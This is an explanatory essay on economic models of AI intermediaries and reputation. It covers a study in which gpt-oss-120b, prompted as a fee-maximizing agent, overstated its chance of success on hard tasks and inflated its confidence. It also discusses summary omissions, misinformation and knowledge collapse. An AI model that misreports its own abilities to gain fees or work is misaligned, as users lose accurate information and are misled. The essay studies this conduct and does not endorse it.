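A company that wants its users to come back has a reason to keep its assistant honest, since users who catch it misleading them may stop relying on it. The models discussed so far leave this reason out. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how it can work. When people can't tell what an adviser wants, they judge it by its record, so the adviser gains credibility by giving accurate and useful information. In some situations, though, the adviser benefits from using that credibility to mislead them.

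In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), who all also worked on the herding model, apply the idea that reputation restrains false reports to an AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task. The agent reports on itself rather than on a restaurant or a car, so it is not an intermediary in the usual sense. But it is a good test of the idea because the user can compare its report with the outcome. In the model, reputation reduces false reports but does not eliminate them, and it is least effective when users trust the agent most.

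### The last task

A user has two tasks in turn, such as two features to add to a program. She can do each one herself, which always works, or pay the agent a fee to try. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it before it reports its chance of success. Honest agents always report the true chance, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees, which they collect even if they fail. Agents also differ in ability, which is the share of tasks that are easy for them. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has. She learns from its reports and results, but she sees a result only if she delegates the task.

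Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a user, doing it herself takes effort worth 4, and the agent's fee is 1. Doing it herself leaves her with 6. Delegating leaves her, on average, with 10 times the chance of success, minus 1, so she delegates only if that chance is at least 0.7. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones, so she would like to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

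On the last task, a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation, so it reports a high chance whenever that gets it hired. The table assumes half of agents are honest and shows gains per task compared with having no agent.

| | 60% of tasks are easy | 40% of tasks are easy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with a high report | 60% of all tasks | 40% of all tasks |
| Hard tasks with a high report | 20% of all tasks | 30% of all tasks |
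| Chance of success after a high report | 0.775 | 0.686 |
| What the user does | delegates after a high report | does every task herself |
| Her gain if all agents were honest | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Her actual gain | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first column, three-quarters of high reports come from easy tasks, so the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. In the second column, the chance is just below 0.7, so she ignores all reports. Honest agents with easy tasks lose the work too, because she can't tell them apart from the others.

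Arghal and colleagues call these two cases conditional trust and distrust. Which one applies depends on the number of easy tasks for each hard task that a strategic agent reports as easy. With these numbers, conditional trust requires a ratio of at least (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 1.5. The ratio is 3 in the first column and 1.33 in the second. At exactly 1.5, the user is indifferent after a high report.

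The user may also show blind trust, delegating regardless of what the agent reports. If 70% of tasks are easy, the average chance of success is 0.75, so she would delegate even without a report. Strategic agents then get the fee either way and have no reason not to report backwards, giving a low chance of success for easy tasks and a high one for hard tasks. If they do, and half of agents are honest, the false reports exactly cancel out the true ones, so she is right to ignore all reports. Conditional trust is also possible under the same beliefs, and the model does not determine which kind of trust occurs.

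### Why honest reporting breaks down

Reputation can matter only on the first of the two tasks. Suppose the user believes that every agent reports honestly. She takes a high report as proof that the task is easy, and because easy tasks fail one time in ten, she attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report a high chance of success, collect the fee and risk nothing. If it told the truth, it would lose the fee and also look less able, since able agents get fewer hard tasks. So honest reporting by all agents is not an equilibrium on either task.

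The proof for the first task assumes that, on the second task, the user and the agent will not end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both than another. Without this assumption, honest reporting is possible, but only when the agent would earn the same whatever it reported.

The result also depends on easy tasks sometimes failing. If they never did, a failure on a task the agent had called easy would expose a lie. An agent that cared enough about its next fee could then report honestly the first time, provided that users did not trust it less for admitting that a task was hard. Reputation therefore works better when users can tell clearly from the result whether the report was true.

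### How much bluffing reputation prevents

An agent bluffs when it reports a high chance of success on a hard task. Suppose that half of tasks are easy for every agent, so that differences in ability don't obscure the effect of honesty. After a high report on the second task, the user delegates if she thinks the probability that the agent is honest is at least 1/3.

On the first task, a bluff always earns the fee but fails 60% of the time. If a failure would cost the agent its next fee, bluffing every time is worthwhile only if the agent values the first fee at more than 60% of the second. An agent that values the two equally therefore always bluffs. A patient agent, which values the first fee at less than 60% of the second, bluffs less often. It can't stop, because users would then excuse every failure and bluffing would become worthwhile again. Instead, it bluffs just often enough that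 a failure leaves the user undecided about hiring it again.

The table works out the consequences for the first task. In each row, the true share of honest agents matches what users believe.

| Belief that the agent is honest | How often patient strategic agents bluff | Hard tasks reported as easy, if strategic agents are patient | Same, if they are impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% | 50% |
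| 0.6 | 33% | 13% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, concern for reputation reduces strategic agents' bluffing from every hard task to one in six. But as users become more confident that agents are honest, they excuse failures more readily, and strategic agents bluff more. Once that confidence reaches 0.8, users still trust an agent after a failure, so even a very patient strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. Over this range, the rate of false reports (third column) rises from 8% to 20%, even though the share of strategic agents falls from half to a fifth.

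When users are also unsure of an agent's ability, patient agents do not always bluff more as trust rises. If admitting that a task is hard would make an agent look too weak to hire again, the equilibrium is different, and agents bluff less as trust rises. Trust can also be so fragile that an agent loses it by giving a high report, even if the task succeeds. A strategic agent then bluffs every time only if it values its first fee more than its second.

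Agents may also under-report, claiming that an easy task is hard. A low report can benefit an agent because if the user then does the task herself, she never sees the agent fail. But an agent will give up a likely success only if the user treats low reports at least as well as high ones. Honest agents make this harder to sustain because they report every easy task as easy. If a quarter of agents are honest, strategic agents must report a high chance of success at least 33 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones for a high report to suggest that a task is hard. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting always comes with over-reporting and requires users to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest.

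### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, so any false report had to be deliberate or a mistake in reasoning, not a misjudgment of the task. The user needed a chance of at least 0.6. The experiment tested each of 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability with each of four weights on the first fee. It collected 20 reports on each kind of task in each of these 100 cases, for a total of 4,000.

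The model reported a high chance of success on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. It also did so on 98% of easy tasks, so it almost never under-reported. The table compares its over-reporting with the theory's predictions. "Patient" is the average result for the three lower weights on the first fee, and "impatient" is the result for the highest weight.

| Effect of one failed bluff on the user's trust | Patient: measured | Patient: predicted | Impatient: measured | Impatient: predicted |
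|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Trust is lost | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |
| No trust to begin with | 45% | no prediction | 53% | no prediction |

In the last row, the user would not delegate no matter what the model reported, so the model could gain nothing by bluffing. Excluding those cases raises the overall rate from 56% to 61%.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts mainly because it predicted the user's behavior poorly. When a high report was certain to get it hired, it estimated the chance at only 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to earn less than half of it. Its choices were largely consistent with these mistaken estimates. When its estimated payoffs for the reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time. A model that predicts users' behavior better might therefore bluff more, at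 least where users' trust is secure.

As in the car simulation, the motive came from the prompt, which told the model to maximize its payoff, described it as strategic, and explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the headline result comes from the version with the least bluffing.

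In a second experiment, the same model answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right. Each comparison matched its response when simply asked for an answer and a confidence level with its response to the same question as the agent in the game. Many questions were used more than once, which gave 1,088 comparisons.

| | Plain request | In the game |
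|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but most of the increase came from less accurate answers, so inflated reports can explain only part of it. Arghal and colleagues could not identify why accuracy fell. The third row is stronger evidence of distortion. The game roughly halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which users need to decide when to delegate. More than half of the reports in the game claimed complete certainty.

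On questions where the model had stated a confidence below 60% when asked outside the game, it claimed at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of those answers might have reached 60% anyway, because the model's stated confidence can vary from one attempt to the next. Asking for its confidence twice outside the game would show how many.

### Destroyed information and exploited trust

A false report can harm a user in two ways. It may lead her to delegate a task she should have done herself, which she could avoid by being more skeptical. Or it may make true reports less useful because she can no longer tell which ones to believe, and skepticism does not help with that.

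In the earlier last-task example, where 40% of tasks are easy, honest agents would leave the user with an average of 6.8 per task. A *sophisticated* user, who knows how agents report, does every task herself and gets 6. A *naive* user, who takes reports at face value, delegates after every high report and gets 5.9, less than she would get without the agent. Compared with honest reporting, she loses 0.9, of which 0.8 comes from destroyed information and 0.1 from exploited trust. The sophisticated user loses only the 0.8.

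Arghal and colleagues apply the same accounting to the reports of gpt-oss-120b in the first experiment. They calculate the users' side instead of having people play it. On average, a naive user loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to honest agents. Destroyed information accounts for 71% of that loss, and its share rises from 59% when users believe that 10% of agents are honest to 95% when they believe that 90% are. The most misleading version of the prompt raises the total loss from 68% to 85% of the gains.

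The 71% figure applies when the agent's reports are fixed. No user can recover that part of the loss by interpreting them better, but changing the reports could still recover it. In the model, there is no rival agent to hire and no penalty for a false report, and users never delegate a task just to find out what an agent can do.

The size of the loss is less certain than it appears, because the experiment measured only the first task. About two-thirds of the naive user's loss comes from the second task, where the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff. The theory predicts this behavior, but it overestimated how much the model would bluff on the first task.

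More capable agents do less damage. If all agents are strategic and none are able, meaning only 20% of tasks are easy for them, the naive user loses 562% of the gains that honest agents would have brought. If all are able instead, with 80% of tasks easy, she loses 36%. She is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Using the measured bluffing rate for both tasks would lower the losses to about 405% and 27%.

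These percentages exaggerate the effect of ability, because weak agents would bring little gain even if they were honest. Measured in finished tasks, the naive user's loss over two tasks falls from 0.56 to 0.14 as ability rises, which is a factor of 4, while the percentage loss falls by a factor of nearly 16. The calculation also assumes that weak agents bluff as often as able ones. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described it as weak, which would lower the loss slightly.

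Knowing how agents report can hurt a user who is wrong about how honest and able the agents are. When all agents are strategic and more than 73% are able, the naive user does better than one who knows the reporting rule but still holds the experiment's range of beliefs about honesty and ability. When the informed user sees a failure, they conclude that the agent is probably weak, and so they turn away agents worth hiring.

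### When reputation silences an honest adviser

The honest agents in this model always tell the truth, so they never adjust a report to protect their reputations. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an honest adviser who can adjust her reports for that reason. She wants what the decision-maker wants, but he thinks she may be biased toward one choice.

Suppose that half of shopping assistants want to give good advice and the other half are biased, always recommending a purchase because they earn a commission. An assistant's information about a product is right 75% of the time. An unbiased assistant learns that a product is probably good, recommends it and turns out to be right. The buyer should still trust the assistant less after this. Biased assistants recommend everything, so a recommendation is evidence of bias, and the probability that this assistant is unbiased falls from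 50% to 43%. If the product turns out to be bad, it falls to 20%. If the assistant had advised against buying, the buyer would have known that the assistant was unbiased, because biased assistants never do that.

A good assistant that wants the buyer to listen next time has a reason to advise against good products. Morris proves that the first piece of advice conveys no information if the next decision is sufficiently more important than the current one. Good assistants would warn against products so often that a warning would mean little, and biased ones would lose their reason to behave differently.

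In Sobel's model, reputation supports honesty because, as Morris explains, the bad adviser wants the opposite of what the decision-maker wants. This adviser gains when its advice is wrong, so correct advice is evidence of good intentions. With the same numbers, if bad assistants always reversed what they had learned, a correct recommendation would raise the buyer's belief that the assistant is good from 0.5 to 0.75. A good assistant could then tell the truth without hurting its reputation. An assistant that earns a commission on every sale is closer to the bad adviser in Morris's model, who always wants the same action.

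Even in that model, reputation can help, because it may lead biased advisers to tell the truth more often and it lets the decision-maker learn whom to trust. If the first decision matters more than the second, good advisers can tell the truth both times, and the decision-maker benefits from tracking their records. The information loss also depends on the adviser's evidence being uncertain and impossible to check. An adviser who had perfect information, or who could later prove what she had known, could be honest without losing credibility. So could one who valued telling the truth enough for its own sake.

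The same pressure exists in the Confidence Game, although its honest agents cannot respond to it. Suppose again that half of agents are honest, half of tasks are easy, and every strategic agent bluffs. If an honest agent reports an easy task as easy and then succeeds, the user's belief that it is honest falls from 0.5 to 0.41. Reporting the task as hard would have raised that belief to 1. An honest agent that cared about future work could therefore have a reason to report easy tasks as hard, and the user would then lose information from honest agents too.

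## How do AI intermediaries lose precision without a motive to mislead?

The agent in the Confidence Game knew its chance of success and earned fees by overstating it. AI systems also lose information when nobody benefits. A summary may omit the main event in a video, or an assistant may polish everyone's writing until readers can tell little about a writer from good writing.

### Summaries that leave out the main event

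The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found a significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers that AI assistants gave in mid-2025. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the figure is a baseline, not a current error rate. It also doesn't measure how the errors affect readers.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied both the errors and their effect. They first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, gives the details. There were only two videos, both 25-second animations made in the game Grand Theft Auto V. They showed the same accident, with a stop sign at the corner in one and a yield sign in the other. The prompt asked for a factual account of everything important in at least 300 words, so the models had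 plenty of room for detail.

The 20 summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and 19 of them never mentioned the collision. ChatGPT and Gemini omitted about the same amount, but 30% of ChatGPT's summaries contained critical inaccuracies, compared with all of Gemini's. The two videos are nearly the same, so the summaries are effectively 20 attempts at one task. They show that a summary can miss the main point of a recording, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens with other footage.

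The memory experiment had more data behind it. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the analysis included 328 people. They watched the video and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a ChatGPT summary that named either the right road sign or the wrong one. The researchers then asked which sign had been in the video and told participants to answer from their memory of the video. Of those who had read the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the wrong one. If people were choosing between the two signs, 44.8% is slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

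A diner who knows that a signal is weak can fall back on what she already believed. These participants had seen the evidence themselves, but a later summary still displaced it. Telling them that an AI rather than a human transcriber had written the text made no significant difference.

The wrong sign was included deliberately, so the experiment measures what an error does once it is in a summary. The 20 test summaries don't show how often ChatGPT would make this error by itself. A false detail may also affect readers differently from a missing one. An earlier experiment, described in PsyPost's *conversational ai can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, found a much weaker effect. People who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than the comparison groups, and the difference could have been due to chance. A conversation with a misleading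 chatbot had the largest effect in that study.

### Brevity and lost qualifications

Some omissions come from trying to please the reader. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that had stored a note that the user was anxious and preferred short answers. The user then asked for a simple answer. The table shows how often the answers lacked information the user needed for a decision, first with no correction and then with two different corrections.

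| Model | No correction | Told to say if it left details out | Lists must-know points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Haiku | 23% | 13% | 10% |

In the last column, the model listed the must-know points without seeing the user's profile, and only then wrote the answer. This restored much of the missing content, so the models evidently had the information and could tell that it mattered, but lost it when tailoring the answer to the user's taste. The instruction in the middle column mostly produced disclaimers. Gemini's silent omissions, for example, fell from 54% to 5%, but a user who learns that something is missing still doesn't know what it is.

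AI summaries of research also tend to state findings more broadly than the original papers do. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) describes an analysis of almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers. Summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to state a general conclusion. The ratio was nine for GPT-4o and 39 for Llama 3.3. In one case, a finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" became a statement that the treatment was effective and safe.

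These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the multiples may not hold for current ones. Telling the models to stay faithful to the source made general conclusions about twice as likely as a plain request for a summary did. A doctor who asked for extra care would have trusted the summary more, even though the request made it less reliable.

Small losses also add up when an assistant edits the same document many times. Suppose each round of editing damages 1% of the facts that are still intact, and nobody compares the result with the original. About 82% of the facts are intact after 20 rounds, and about 61% after 50. Someone who checked only one round would see that 99% of the facts had survived it and might reasonably conclude that the assistant was safe to use.

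### False stories in the sources

An AI system can also pass on someone else's distortion. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reported on an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots answered every prompt that year, and NewsGuard concluded that this loss of caution "has had a real cost." Web search improved some answers but also made the chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

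A newer test had better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard gave chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

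NPR also compared how often each tool failed completely. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, for instance by accepting the question's premise. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them.

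The standard is easier for search engines, which pass with one accurate link even if the user clicks on a different one, whereas a chatbot's user reads the answer itself. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. The comparison is also harder on AI summaries, because a bad summary may appear above a page of accurate links. Google objected that many of the failed responses contained useful context and that such questions are rare. The second objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users get a false answer, because 30 questions about propaganda are not enough to estimate that.

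These errors fit neither of the two categories used so far. The false story serves a government, so it isn't an accident, but the government doesn't own the chatbot, and the chatbot's owner gains nothing from repeating the story. Propaganda can reach a chatbot through its training data as well as through search results. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English.

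### Accepting the default

When AI writes on someone's behalf, the reader learns less about that person. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who know what they want to say and could write it themselves. The AI knows how tastes are distributed in the population but not what a particular user wants. A user can accept the AI's default output, put effort into describing their taste, or write without the AI, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

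In a simplified version, tastes lie on a scale with the AI's default at zero, and a user's payoff falls by the square of the distance between her taste and the text. Describing her taste to the AI lowers her payoff by 1 and moves the text halfway from the default to what she wants. Writing the text herself lowers her payoff by 4 and gives her exactly what she wants.

| Her taste's distance from the default | What she does | The text's distance from the default | Mismatch |
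|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts the default | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | accepts the default | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | describes her taste | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | describes her taste | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | writes it herself | 4 | 0 |

Nobody in the table is worse off than she would be without the AI, because she could still write the text herself for 4. But the reader loses information, because two of the five people, who each used to produce a different text, now send the same one, and even a skilled reader can't tell them apart by it. The texts' average distance from the default falls from 2 to 1.3. Castro and colleagues prove the general result that a user's output is on average closer to the population's mean than her own preference is. They also find, as in the table, that the people whose text ends up furthest from their taste are those between the most typical and the most unusual.

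The same laziness lets a bias in the AI spread. If the default moved from 0 to 0.2, a user whose taste is exactly 0 would lose only 0.04 by accepting it, far too little to justify the effort of correcting it. But every text by someone who accepts the default would shift by the full 0.2. In the full model too, a small directional bias barely affects users' satisfaction but influences what they write, even when they try to correct for it.

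### Applications that no longer separate candidates

Losing some personal style may not matter much in an email, but it can matter more in a job application, which an employer reads to judge the applicant's ability. The employer can do this only if a weak applicant would find it too hard to write what a strong one writes. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies what happens when AI makes this imitation easier.

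The following numbers illustrate his model. Suppose being taken for a strong applicant instead of a weak one is worth 10. Raising the quality of a letter by one unit takes effort worth 2 for a strong applicant and 4 for a weak one. Without AI, strong applicants write letters of quality 2.5, which takes effort worth 5. Matching that would take a weak applicant effort worth 10, as much as she could gain, so she doesn't try.

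Now suppose that an AI writes the letter and applicants only edit it, which costs strong applicants 0.6 per unit of quality and weak ones 0.8. Competing providers sell the AI's writing at its computing cost of 0.2 per unit. Weak applicants can now imitate strong ones for 1 per unit, so a letter must have a quality of 10 to deter them. Strong applicants pay 0.8 per unit, or 8 in total. They spend 60% more than before, even though each unit costs them 60% less, and the employer learns the same thing as before.

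The letters can also stop distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones altogether. Suppose that 70% of applicants are strong and that a single provider charges 4.8 for a subscription, with no charge per use. In one equilibrium, everyone submits a letter of quality 1.5. Strong applicants write it by hand for 3, and weak ones spend 6, including the subscription. The employer then treats every applicant as average, which is worth 7 to each applicant.

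A strong applicant who tries to stand out with a slightly better letter gives the employer no reason to think she is strong, because weak applicants, who have already paid for their subscriptions, could make the same improvement with less extra effort. Improving a letter is harder for weak applicants than for her only above a quality of 15. Reaching that level would reduce her payoff by at least 10.8, and being recognized as strong would raise it by only 3.

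| | No AI | AI sold at cost | Subscription of 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strong applicants' letters | 2.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Quality of weak applicants' letters | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does the letter reveal ability? | yes | yes | no |
| Effort and computing used, per applicant | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.55 |

The last row leaves out the subscription fee because it only moves money from applicants to the provider. The outcome where letters reveal nothing is the cheapest by this measure. Vaccari's measure of welfare counts applicants, the employer and the provider, so it can rise when letters become uninformative, as long as the employer doesn't lose too much from its mistakes. It can also fall when letters remain perfectly informative, as in the middle column.

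Two 2025 studies that Vaccari cites provide some evidence that real job applications have become less informative. They are *Making Talk Cheap*, by Galdin and Silbert, and a study by Cui and colleagues, which also finds that employers now rely more on work histories. He also cites a 2026 study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, in which the cover letters of weaker applicants improved the most. This matches his model, which assumes that weaker applicants save more effort with each unit of AI help.

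### Models that retrain on what people believe

Text that people write with AI, or after reading AI output, can end up in the next model's training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 bushfires, then asked for accounts of the fires. The models presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral posts and 3 of 36 after training on corrected ones. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. The three training runs produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

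Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors of this kind die out or grow as models and people keep learning from each other. They track the average distance of people's beliefs from the truth, *s*, and the distance of the AI's output from the truth, *a*. Each round changes both:

- people: *s*′ = *ms* + *ka*
- AI: *a*′ = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*s*

Here *m* is how strongly people pass on one another's errors, *k* is how much of the AI's error reaches them, and *g* is the share of old data in the AI's retraining. The errors die out if *m* + *k* is less than 1 and can grow without limit if it is greater than 1.

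Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI, checking or forgetting removes 20% of all errors each round, and reposting and ranking algorithms multiply whatever people pass to one another by 1.5. Then *m* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.84 and *k* is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for a total of 1.08. If the AI never retrained and its error stayed at 1, people's error would settle at 0.24/(1 − 0.84) = 1.5. An AI that retrains on those people learns from a source less accurate than itself, so its error grows, which then increases theirs. If half of the training data is old, both errors grow by about 6% a round.

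If sharing multiplies errors by 1.2 instead, *m* drops to about 0.67 and people's error would settle at 0.73 times the AI's. Retraining then improves the AI, and both errors fall to zero as long as the AI makes no new ones. If each round of retraining also adds a small fixed error, the AI's long-run error is 3.7 times what it would be if the social part of its training data were accurate.

In the unstable case, people's errors would grow even faster without the AI, by 20% a round, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The AI slows the growth because the model amplifies what people tell one another but not what the AI tells them. In this model, adding AI never destabilizes a society whose errors would die out without it. However, retraining can keep errors growing that would have stayed bounded if the AI's own error had been held constant. The equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth,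 so they can show that errors start to grow but not how large they become.

Retraining can reduce variety even if the AI makes no errors. In the model of Castro and colleagues, texts written with AI cluster around the AI's default, and an AI trained on them underestimates how much tastes vary. Steering the AI toward an unusual taste then takes more effort, so fewer people do it. If everyone uses the AI and tastes have a limited symmetric range, all texts eventually become the same. People who choose to write without the AI prevent this because their work brings variety back into the training data.

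### How to tell an accident from a strategy

One clue to motive is who benefits from the errors. Neither OpenAI nor Google gains when a summary leaves out a car accident, and a company trying to please users would want it included. Overstated research findings are harder to classify. According to Inside Higher Ed, the researchers speculated that tuning models to be helpful may make them less likely to express uncertainty, because people may give lower ratings to a precise but complicated answer. If so, leaving out qualifications serves the objective the company trained for and counts as strategic distortion, even though nobody at the company wanted exaggerated science.

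Errors that favor sellers can also arise without any arrangement with a seller. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a summary by a human. In an experiment covered in ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, people were willing to pay 4.5% more for products when the summary had made the review's framing more positive. A shop would profit from such a shift, but a model that generally tends to sound positive would produce it for a consumer group too.

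Varying the incentive can show whether an assistant's errors come from a habit or a motive. Suppose an assistant compares two phones, and a researcher randomly chooses which maker pays the assistant's owner a commission. If errors favor phone A in 7% of answers and phone B in 3%, regardless of who pays, the assistant favors A for some other reason, perhaps because A appears more often in its training data. If errors instead favor the paying maker's phone in 7% of answers and the other phone in 3%, the commission is the cause.

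To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% at the usual significance level, such a test would need about 2,200 answers with each incentive. It should also change only the owner's incentive. The assistants in *Remembered as Brief* left out more or less depending on their instructions, even though no owner gained from the difference. If a sponsored prompt also asked for shorter answers, the test couldn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of that instruction.

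A bias trained into a model is harder to find, because the model may keep it regardless of what the prompt says about commissions. Someone inside the company could train two versions with different rewards and compare them, much as Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF. Outsiders can compare answers from before and after a commercial deal. But because companies update their models for many reasons, outsiders would also need to track similar products not part of any deal to see what would have changed anyway.

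An accidental error can also persist because it earns the company money. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. A company that fixes the errors that cost it money and leaves the ones that earn it money will end up with a biased system without having designed one. Researchers could test for this by reporting equal numbers of errors that favor and hurt a company's interests and comparing how quickly it corrects each kind.

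## Can less precise information leave people better off?

Blackwell proved that a person deciding alone never gains from having a signal garbled. His result holds everything else fixed, including how much she learns on her own, what others are willing to tell her and how they use the same information. If any of these changes with the signal's precision, a less precise signal can leave people better off. This happened in the herding model, where a slightly weaker signal for the first diner let later diners learn more.

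### When good advice replaces learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to shared knowledge when AI advice is good enough that people stop working things out. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of her own case, such as how much risk she can bear. Studying gives her both. She studies for her own benefit, but what she learns about bonds also adds a little to shared knowledge. The AI advises her only about her own case.

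In the model, each member of a cohort makes one guess about the general state of the world and one about her own case. A guess is right if it is within 1 of the truth. Its accuracy τ here means one divided by the variance of its error, so τ can be any positive number, unlike the probability *q* used for the diner's signal. The guess is right with probability *G*(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

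Let *X* be the accuracy of general knowledge and *Y* the accuracy of what she knows about her own case. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both guesses are right, and her expected payoff is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α,

where *e* is her effort and α sets how fast its cost rises. Two equations connect effort to knowledge:

- her own case: *Y* = σ⁻² + λ₁*e* + τ_A
- general knowledge in the next cohort: 1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ₂*Ie*) + Σ²

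Here σ⁻² is what she knows without effort or advice, τ_A is the AI's accuracy, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how productive effort is. *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how fast the world changes, making old knowledge obsolete.

She raises her effort, *e*, until the extra gain, *G*(*X*)λ₁*g*(*Y*), equals the extra cost, *e*^(α−1), where *g* is the slope of *G*. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because knowing her own case is useless without it. AI advice reduces the gain from effort because it leaves her less to find out. The AI's accuracy does not appear in the second equation, but it reduces *e*, which leaves the next cohort with less general knowledge.

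The table shows where a well-informed community ends up for illustrative values (σ⁻² = 0.5, λ₁ = 5, λ₂*I* = 100, Σ² = 0.25, α = 1.2).

| AI accuracy | Effort | General guess is right | Own-case guess is right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 94% | 78% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 92% | 79% | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 90% | 82% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 78% | 85% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 89% | 0 |

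The payoff peaks at an AI accuracy of about 1.1. When accuracy reaches about 1.69, the payoff drops abruptly from 0.43 to zero because people no longer study enough to sustain general knowledge.

The first people to adopt the more accurate AI would not notice a problem. If a community switched from an AI of accuracy 1.0 to one of accuracy 2.0, the first cohort's payoff would rise from 0.71 to 0.80. The second cohort would get 0.72 and the third 0.66, and each later cohort would inherit less general knowledge than the one before.

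General knowledge can collapse suddenly only if effort falls by more than 4% when the return to it falls by 1% (in the model's terms, if 1/(α − 1) is above 4; in the table it is 5). If effort responds less, general knowledge shrinks gradually. The long-run payoff still has a single peak and still approaches zero as the AI's accuracy grows without limit. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers the payoff. Pooling what people learn more widely always raises the payoff.

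Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could help by adding noise to AI advice. If general knowledge has already declined, the regulator would first block the advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff. In the example, the regulator would cap an AI of accuracy 2.0 at about 1.1.

### How likely is a collapse of knowledge?

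Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people who learn benefit others and that AI advice can erode this benefit, but dispute that this leads to collapse. They object that the model divides knowledge too rigidly into two types, that it assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how much AI changes people's effort. They also point to a long record of similar alarms about earlier technologies and doubt that any government could make companies degrade their AI on purpose.

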